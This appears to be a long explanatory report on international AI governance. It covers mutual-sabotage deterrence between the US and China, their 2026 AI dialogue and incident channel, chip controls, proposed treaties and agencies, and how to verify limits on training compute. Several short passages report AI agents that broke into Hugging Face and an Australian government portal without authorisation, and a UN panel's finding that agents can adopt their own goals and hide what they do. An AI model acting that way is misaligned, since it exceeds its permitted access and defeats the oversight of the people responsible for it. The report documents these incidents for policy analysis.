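Two governments that cannot agree to slow down might still do so out of fear of each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state could use sole control of superintelligence to dominate all the others, or could destroy them by losing control of it. Rivals therefore have strong reason to stop such a project before it is finished.

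The United States and China also have the means to disrupt each other's AI projects, because advanced AI depends on large data centres that are hard to hide and fairly easy to disrupt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and ends with missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already exists. They advise governments to make it more stable, for instance by saying what would provoke them and building data centres far from cities.

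In the game above, even unreliable sabotage could deter a racer. Suppose that p is 0.1 and that a sabotaged racer ends up with 1, the same as a loser. If sabotage succeeds one time in four, racing alone is worth 2.95 instead of 3.6, slightly less than the 3 from mutual restraint. So a moderate threat of sabotage could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without a treaty.

Critics doubt that the threat would be believed or carried out in time. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress is gradual and has no obvious moment at which to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies may miss important advances, such as a better algorithm that needs no new data centre. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman,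 Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the nuclear comparison that year. The comparison is flawed in an important way, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack on a country that has not yet attacked anyone.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a precise red line, as nuclear deterrence often had to. That answers the objection about vagueness better than the one about effectiveness. The Stuxnet computer worm, the obvious precedent, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and delayed Iran's enrichment programme but did not end it. An AI developer that kept copies of its work could resume training elsewhere, perhaps in secret and with better defences.

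MAIM is also vulnerable to accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal without anyone ordering them to. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing would have had trouble telling an escaped test from American sabotage. Governments that rely on threats of sabotage therefore need a quick and credible way to tell each other that an intrusion was accidental.

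### From Geneva to the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of them, since neither government was planning to let a computer launch missiles. But both governments included it in their public accounts of the meeting, which showed that they could agree on a limit and say so openly. The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

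The 2026 dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and they agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue with an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted to discuss protocols for runaway agents and for attacks by non-state groups, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He added that AI labs were free to slow down whenever they liked. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

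Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Each government then published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the State Council "in" November.

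Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's text did not use it. The difference may not matter much, since Trump uses the term to mean any AI. But it would matter if officials later had to decide whether, say, an ordinary chatbot failure was an incident they must report.

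Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the more modest aims of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command and preventing misunderstandings. He expected competition to continue.

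Even the incident channel was unfinished. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

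The choice of threshold would decide most cases. Triolo's would have covered an incident like the Medicare breach, but Chan's probably would not, because Australia found little damage. His point about domestic reporting is even more important, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and OpenAI was slow to report the breach.

A working channel could change what the two governments believe, though not what either gains by racing. Regular reports of agents escaping from tests might bring their estimates of p closer together, and probably raise them. A record of prompt and honest alerts would also give each government some evidence that the other keeps small promises. McGuire is less hopeful, and told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

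### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed a dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November. By early December, neither government had publicly described such a meeting, and no result had been published.

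Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. If that counts as the exchange, its main result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the understanding would not affect the competition between the two countries.

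As described, this understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA found that no written statement issued after the talks mentioned it. In the Chinese account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account does not mention military operations. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

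That week, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies. Parallel national rules could slow both sides down, provided each believed the other was enforcing them.

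### Chips as a bargaining matter

The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, and the new rule took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

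Washington's rule could matter a good deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites these estimates and adds that the rule's effect will depend on how thoroughly the US enforces it.

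*Racing to the Precipice* suggests how the controls might help. In its model, when capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the competitors. Controls that widen the American lead should therefore let American developers take more care. But controls also anger China, and if they double both the lead and the enmity, safety does not change. The benefit also depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. Bessent instead described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is a reason to keep extending it.

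Export controls can also help by giving the United States something to trade. It could offer chips in return for limits on how China uses them, or for access to Chinese test results, but so far it has not publicly made such an offer. Trump suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but he attached no safety conditions.

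The value of that bargaining chip may be falling. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said that Chinese orders had been few because China is trying to build its own chips. He thought it "probably many years behind". If he is right, American chips will keep their value in a negotiation for some time, but every Chinese factory that the controls encourage shortens that time. (Low demand for the H200 does not show that China would refuse a better chip.)

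China is likely to see any cap on AI development that leaves the controls in place as making its disadvantage permanent. Its commerce ministry said that the November rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. This loss of trust is the most damaging effect the controls can have in an assurance game, because a government that thinks its rival has just broken one understanding will expect less restraint under the next.

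The damage has been limited so far. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027. The two countries can apparently talk about AI risks while they fight over chips, at least as long as neither has to give up much in the talks.

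A real slowdown would require major concessions, which would make it hard to leave chips out of the negotiations. The officials who would have to combine the two subjects are already involved. Bessent leads the AI dialogue, and his department helped write the November chip rule, according to Mint. But if everything runs through the trade mechanism, a dispute over tariffs or minerals could also stop the talks on AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

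## What new international bodies or treaties have been proposed?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has proposed an institution that could hold the other to a limit. Researchers, retired diplomats and company heads have designed several such institutions. One proposal, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, addresses the General Assembly directly. Nine experts wrote the report in 2025 for a group of the Assembly's former presidents.

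### The former presidents' report

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly is an association of former Assembly presidents, not a UN organ. It dates from 1997, according to a memorandum that Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine sent to the United Nations in 2009. The three governments wanted the Assembly to make the council an official observer. Some delegations objected that it did not qualify because it was not an intergovernmental organisation, and the sponsors withdrew their draft, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

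No government negotiated the report and the Assembly has not adopted it, but NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* described it as a warning from the United Nations, and Radiance News (2025) attributed it to the UN's top leadership. The council's own declaration of April 2025, from a meeting of 14 former presidents in Bratislava, reached the UN only as an annex to a letter from Slovakia, as the header of UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025) shows. Any member state can circulate a document this way without committing anyone else to it.

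The panel's members are more influential than the council's legal status would suggest. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a think tank, chaired it. Its members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, a Chinese specialist in AI governance. They sent the report to the Assembly's president and published it on 28 May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

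The panel argued that AGI might arrive before 2030 and that international rules take years to build, so governments should start at once. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on British futurist David Wood's blog dw2, reproduces the main passages of the panel's text. The panel listed dangers including new weapons, attacks on infrastructure, extreme concentration of power and an irreversible loss of control. It asked for a special session of the General Assembly, which a majority of members can call, to consider four proposals.

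A Global AGI Observatory would track research and give governments early warnings. The UN's Scientific Panel already does part of this, and its first assessment went to every government in July 2026. But it cannot demand to see unreleased models, and an early warning would have to come from those. In May, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026) quoted Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that it had no working group on AGI. Bengio said most members worried more about current harms and inequality, and he expected them to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. He seems to have been too pessimistic, because after the Hugging Face breach the panel concluded that agents can adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

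The panel also wanted an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. Certifiers would have to verify that a system shares human values and does not deceive anyone. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and the panel wrote that leading developers have "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. For now, an honest certifier would have to refuse every applicant, which amounts to a ban. Certifiers could already check something narrower, such as whether a developer properly seals off its test environments, and this might have helped at OpenAI.

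The panel's proposed UN Framework Convention on AGI would work in two stages. States would first join a treaty that sets shared objectives, then add protocols with specific duties. The panel suggested tiers of risk, with responses ranging from standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems, plus "red lines or tripwires" on development. Governments used this method to protect the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention did not require cuts in harmful chemicals, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol did. Climate policy is a less encouraging precedent, since the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding emissions targets. The ozone talks were easier partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, whereas frontier AI developers have no substitute for a more capable model.

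The fourth and most cautious proposal is to study whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. Glenn has since suggested that a "Committee of the Willing" could carry out the study. The leaders' call of September 2026 is about as cautious, since its signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution.

Progress at the UN itself has been slow. According to Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, the former presidents discussed the report, UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. In May 2026, a year after the report was published, Glenn's slides still listed a request by member states for a special session as an idea to discuss.

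### The Club of Rome letter

The Club of Rome, a think tank best known for its 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, took up the request for a special session on AGI in its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*. The letter's 43 signatories, including the economist Kate Raworth, endorsed the former presidents' report. They asked the president's office to send the report to all member states immediately and brief them on it, as a step towards the session. They also asked for a working group on AGI within the Scientific Panel.

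The Club of Rome headlined its 16 March press release *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), but the letter's signatories asked only for a non-emergency special session.

They argued that action was urgent partly because the Scientific Panel would need a full year to produce its first results, by which time AI would have advanced by several generations. But the Panel published a preliminary report less than four months later. Their other complaint, that the Panel's terms of reference do not reflect the urgency of AGI, has proved more accurate.

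The letter also shows how few people are behind the idea. Glenn signed it in support of a report from a panel he had chaired, and its addressees included Bengio, who had helped write that report. A special session needs support from governments, and foreign ministries that want to discuss AI can already do so at the Global Dialogue. The signatories could answer that the Dialogue covers every aspect of civilian AI, so AGI competes for time there with subjects that most governments find more pressing.

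### Four designs compared

An observatory or a special session would leave open who could actually restrain a developer. The main proposals for doing so follow four designs.

| Design | Function | Powers | Membership | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states keep agreed limits | Inspects and reports, but leaves punishment to others | Nearly every state | The United States and China would have to admit inspectors |
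| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Develops advanced AI in one careful project | Controls only its own research | The states that pay for it, perhaps only allies | It joins the race unless other developers stop |
| Treaty that bans or caps development | Stops training above a set size | Approves or forbids training; sanctions and force in reserve | Led by the United States and China, open to all | Neither leading state wants it |
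| Coalition without the great powers | Sets common rules and pools bargaining power | Market access and export licences | Willing middle-sized states | Most frontier developers lie outside its jurisdiction |

### An inspection agency

This is the most popular of the four designs. In 2023, Guterres expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA (Miotti and Wasil, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). Altman has also said that the world may need something like it. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone.

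Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals closed to it. This is a problem for using the agency as a model for AI, because an AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya but not the AI developers in California and Beijing.

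Supporters can reply that the superpowers have accepted inspectors before. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But the American and Russian inspectors were checking each other's missiles, so the example supports a bilateral arrangement better than it supports a UN agency.

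The nuclear record is also mixed. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has lived with four additional nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, so by their reasoning an AI agency would have to fail even more rarely than the IAEA has.

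The UN has stopped well short of creating an international AI agency. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN expert body that Guterres appointed in 2023, considered an agency, but the closest of its seven recommendations was for an AI office within the UN Secretariat. Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, has gone further in spoken remarks, comparing the institution he wants to the IAEA.

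### A joint laboratory

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed "a kind of CERN for AGI" in February 2025, NDTV reported. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share machines too expensive for any of them alone. Hassabis also wanted a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a "technical UN" involving many countries to decide how to use the results.

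A single international project is appealing because it would have no competitors to race against. Merging teams should therefore reduce the risk from racing, as the *Racing to the Precipice* model suggests, but only if the merger includes the leading teams. A laboratory that Europe and Canada set up alongside the American and Chinese companies would add another team to the race.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research group Forethought, compares an international project outside the UN with one led by the UN. A project outside the UN would be more feasible, need fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and be less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to the race it was meant to end. Forethought prefers an international project to the other feasible options,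 but only tentatively, partly because of the risks of bureaucracy and concentrated power.

Concentration of power is the more serious of these worries. If the laboratory succeeded, whoever controlled it would control the most powerful technology in the world. Its defenders can argue that the present course is worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that control might rest with one to ten people at a private company, while several governments voting on the laboratory's decisions would at least have to persuade one another. This is a fair point against an unregulated company, but it is less convincing against one that answers to a competent regulator, and Forethought treats well-regulated private development as the proper comparison.

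CERN also publishes its findings, which a laboratory with a dangerous model could not safely do. Macron's plan for a pooled open-source model is the closest any government has come to this design.

### A treaty that caps training

Drafts of a treaty to limit the computing power used to train AI have circulated since 2023. *Taking control (2023)* describes the basic scheme, in which governments ban training above one level of computing power, regulate it between that level and a lower one, and leave smaller projects unregulated. Miotti and Wasil wrote a draft the same year and proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit.

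Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft has the following thresholds, where FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
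|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approved techniques and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Holding chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities, within 120 days |

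The last rule makes the others enforceable. The largest cluster that anyone could lawfully keep hidden would have 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10²² FLOP on that cluster takes about a week, so a run of 10²⁴ would take nearly two years.

MIRI's proposed limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that draft treaties generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed MIRI's limit. People could keep using those models but would need a special exemption to train another of that size.

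MIRI's draft calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but would still do it because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the monitoring threshold. A single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress. Without research limits, a cap on computing power would therefore have to keep falling until it covered home computers.

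An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, and each country could veto the technical staff's decisions. This reflects where power lies, but surprise inspections of suspected sites would also need the council's consensus, so as drafted, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

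Under MIRI's draft treaty, each of the two governments would also watch the other with its own satellites and spies, and could act on what it found. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any party could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. In effect, the draft turns the threats of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors described into a conditional treaty right. But these actions could also target countries that never joined and so never promised not to retaliate. MIRI appeals to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

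Civil libertarians also have reason for concern, because governments would track chips and interview researchers. The paper concedes that a repressive state could misuse these powers, but says a company or government with its own superintelligence would be far more dangerous to freedom.

But the main difficulty is that neither leading government wants a halt, as Scher and colleagues admit. They think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to change leaders' minds. In the racing game above, each government did better by racing at a 10% chance of disaster because a disaster counted as 0. If a disaster counts as −100, racing while the rival holds back is worth −6.4 instead of 3.6, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, racing (−7.75) still beats holding back (−9.1), since the disaster would hit both governments. So leaders who took the warning seriously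 would want an agreement, but only with good evidence that the other side was keeping it.

The paper also proposes reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would fit that first stage. Neither government has endorsed the later stages.

### A coalition without the great powers

If the United States and China will not act, other countries could start without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a coalition without either country would slow them only if it controlled something they needed.

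Macron would make market access conditional on safety principles. Scientists have suggested something similar through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit.

Another source of leverage is chipmaking machinery. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed the September leaders' call. A threat to withhold those machines would get the attention of the American and Chinese governments. It would also invite retaliation, and ASML depends on American components, so a Dutch government is unlikely to make the threat alone.

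Treaties without the great powers can influence states outside them, and supporters of this approach can cite the 1997 treaty against landmines as evidence. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but international trade in the mines almost stopped. The restraint weakened once mines became useful again. The United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. Frontier AI is already more useful to the leading states than landmines were to any army in 1997, so a coalition could not rely on disapproval alone to restrain them.

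The 20 countries behind the September call come closest to being such a coalition. So far they have a common text but have not agreed to use any of this leverage together.

### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, addresses what these institutions would need to forbid. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio, Ressa and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

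The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but does not endorse particular ones. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or having it pose as a human. Others concern the systems themselves, such as the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure.

These limits are hard to write as rules. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a ban on AI that advises on weapons of mass destruction, where the effect of the advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. It is also legally debatable whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer's breaches crossed that line, because nobody meant to release them and a platform for sharing models may not be critical infrastructure.

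The campaigners answer that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together, and that red lines are the minimum that even rivals can agree on. The nuclear example supports them, since the United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024. The campaign also cites a text against social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted. This example is weaker because the text is only a recommendation, and some of the governments that adopted it still watch their citizens on a large scale.

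The deadline now looks out of reach. In November 2026, with weeks left, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* gives a more modest aim for the same date: a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would open talks on a binding treaty.

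## Could an agreement to limit AI development be checked?

Any limit on AI development, including the training cap that Scher and colleagues want in a treaty, needs a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. At present, outsiders can find most of the largest data centres but cannot tell what the chips inside are computing. Small sites are much harder to find, and they matter more every year as algorithms improve.

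### Why inspectors would count chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and computing power to train a model. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. Computing power requires specialised chips, which fill buildings, use a lot of electricity and are made in very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*. The computing power used to train a model is also a rough guide to what it will be able to do.

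Much of the later work builds on a design from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. An inspector who walks through a data centre cannot tell useful training from harmful training, because both use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Shavit therefore proposed a system with three parts:

- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
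- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors and the developer then check together that repeating the run would produce the saved weights, without the inspectors taking the data or the model away.
- Governments of countries that make chips account for every chip, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips, and 10,000 of them took part in a forbidden training run. Each chip sampled has a 1% chance of holding evidence of the run, so checking 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding it. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This assumes that the chips keep accurate records, and Shavit left how to ensure that as an open problem.

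### How large a site a big run needs

The length of a training run is the total number of operations (FLOP) divided by the number the chips perform each second. If 100,000 chips each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, together they perform about 4 × 10¹⁹, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days. On 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt each. At that rate, the 29-day run needs about 100 MW. Google's data centre in Omaha is a real site of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Google Omaha* that the site has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s on 237 MW.

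| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power | What a satellite image would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | A huge site, or several large ones |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100 MW | A large data centre |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 MW | Heavy cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²³ | 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

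Satellites do not reliably detect data centres below around 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program Joshua Clymer wrote to classify satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a public program.

A high cap on training would be easier to check from outside a country than a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a firm limit on training, with one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A country would need a million chips for a month, or 100,000 for most of a year, to break the 10²⁷ limit, and other governments would probably notice the site. A thousand chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in a month, so the strictest proposals depend most on cooperation from the states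 they restrain.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

MIRI's draft assumes that the computing power required for a given system falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is about one row down in the table above. A cluster of 10,000 chips that would take 290 days today would then take 32. After four years, about 1,200 chips could do the job in a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss. The rate is uncertain, but a slower one would only delay the problem. If the requirement halved each year, it would fall tenfold in a little over three years.

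Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have the computing power of 904,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2028 on 395 MW, or about 0.44 kilowatts per H100 instead of 1.2. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for a month-long run from about 119 MW today to just under 5 MW in two years. An agreement that kept new chips in monitored buildings would force a secret project to use older ones, but it would not stop algorithms from improving.

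Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have many more sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a broader count than the 700 that Scher and colleagues give. An agency of that size could probably cover the larger data centres but not the smaller ones. A low limit would also apply to universities and ordinary businesses.

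The alternative is to restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors check training runs on monitored chips for forbidden methods and data. This might catch a developer that invented a method in secret and then used it in a large declared run, but it would not catch one that also trained in secret.

### What each method can establish

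| Method | What it detects | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from the declared stock | How many chips a country has, and where | Near for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
| Site inspection | Undeclared chips and tampering at known sites | The layout and security of the site | Possible now |
| Satellites and power records | Most sites above about 10 MW | Little from satellites; power records show how hard a site is working | Possible now, but imprecise |
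| Devices in or beside chips | Forbidden training on declared chips | Possibly code, data and weights, unless the design protects them | Several years of work |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Whatever the agencies manage to find | In use now; reliability unclear |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Possibly trade secrets | Possible soon; reliability unclear |

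A register works best for chips not yet made, because the few factories can record each one as it leaves. Existing chips are harder to track. Of roughly 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. A million H100-class chips in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, but they would draw about a gigawatt and be hard to hide. The more realistic danger is that some of them are spread across many smaller sites.

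China is the hardest case. Epoch AI has to rely on indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips smugglers have taken there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the country's total as an unanswered question. A register would therefore start from a Chinese declaration that Washington could only partly check. It would become more reliable over time if it recorded every new chip, because any hidden chips would age without being replaced.

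Chips could also confirm their location by exchanging timed signals with servers at known positions, since no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. But current chips are not secure enough for these checks to be trusted against a well-resourced state, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research.

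Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and MIRI thinks this could start almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this kind of access can often make up for verification devices that do not exist yet. Rivals have allowed such access before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah while Americans did the same in the Soviet Union. Because an inspector could also be a spy, nuclear inspectors have escorts. Inspectors can see what is in a building when they visit, but they cannot see what the chips computed last month.

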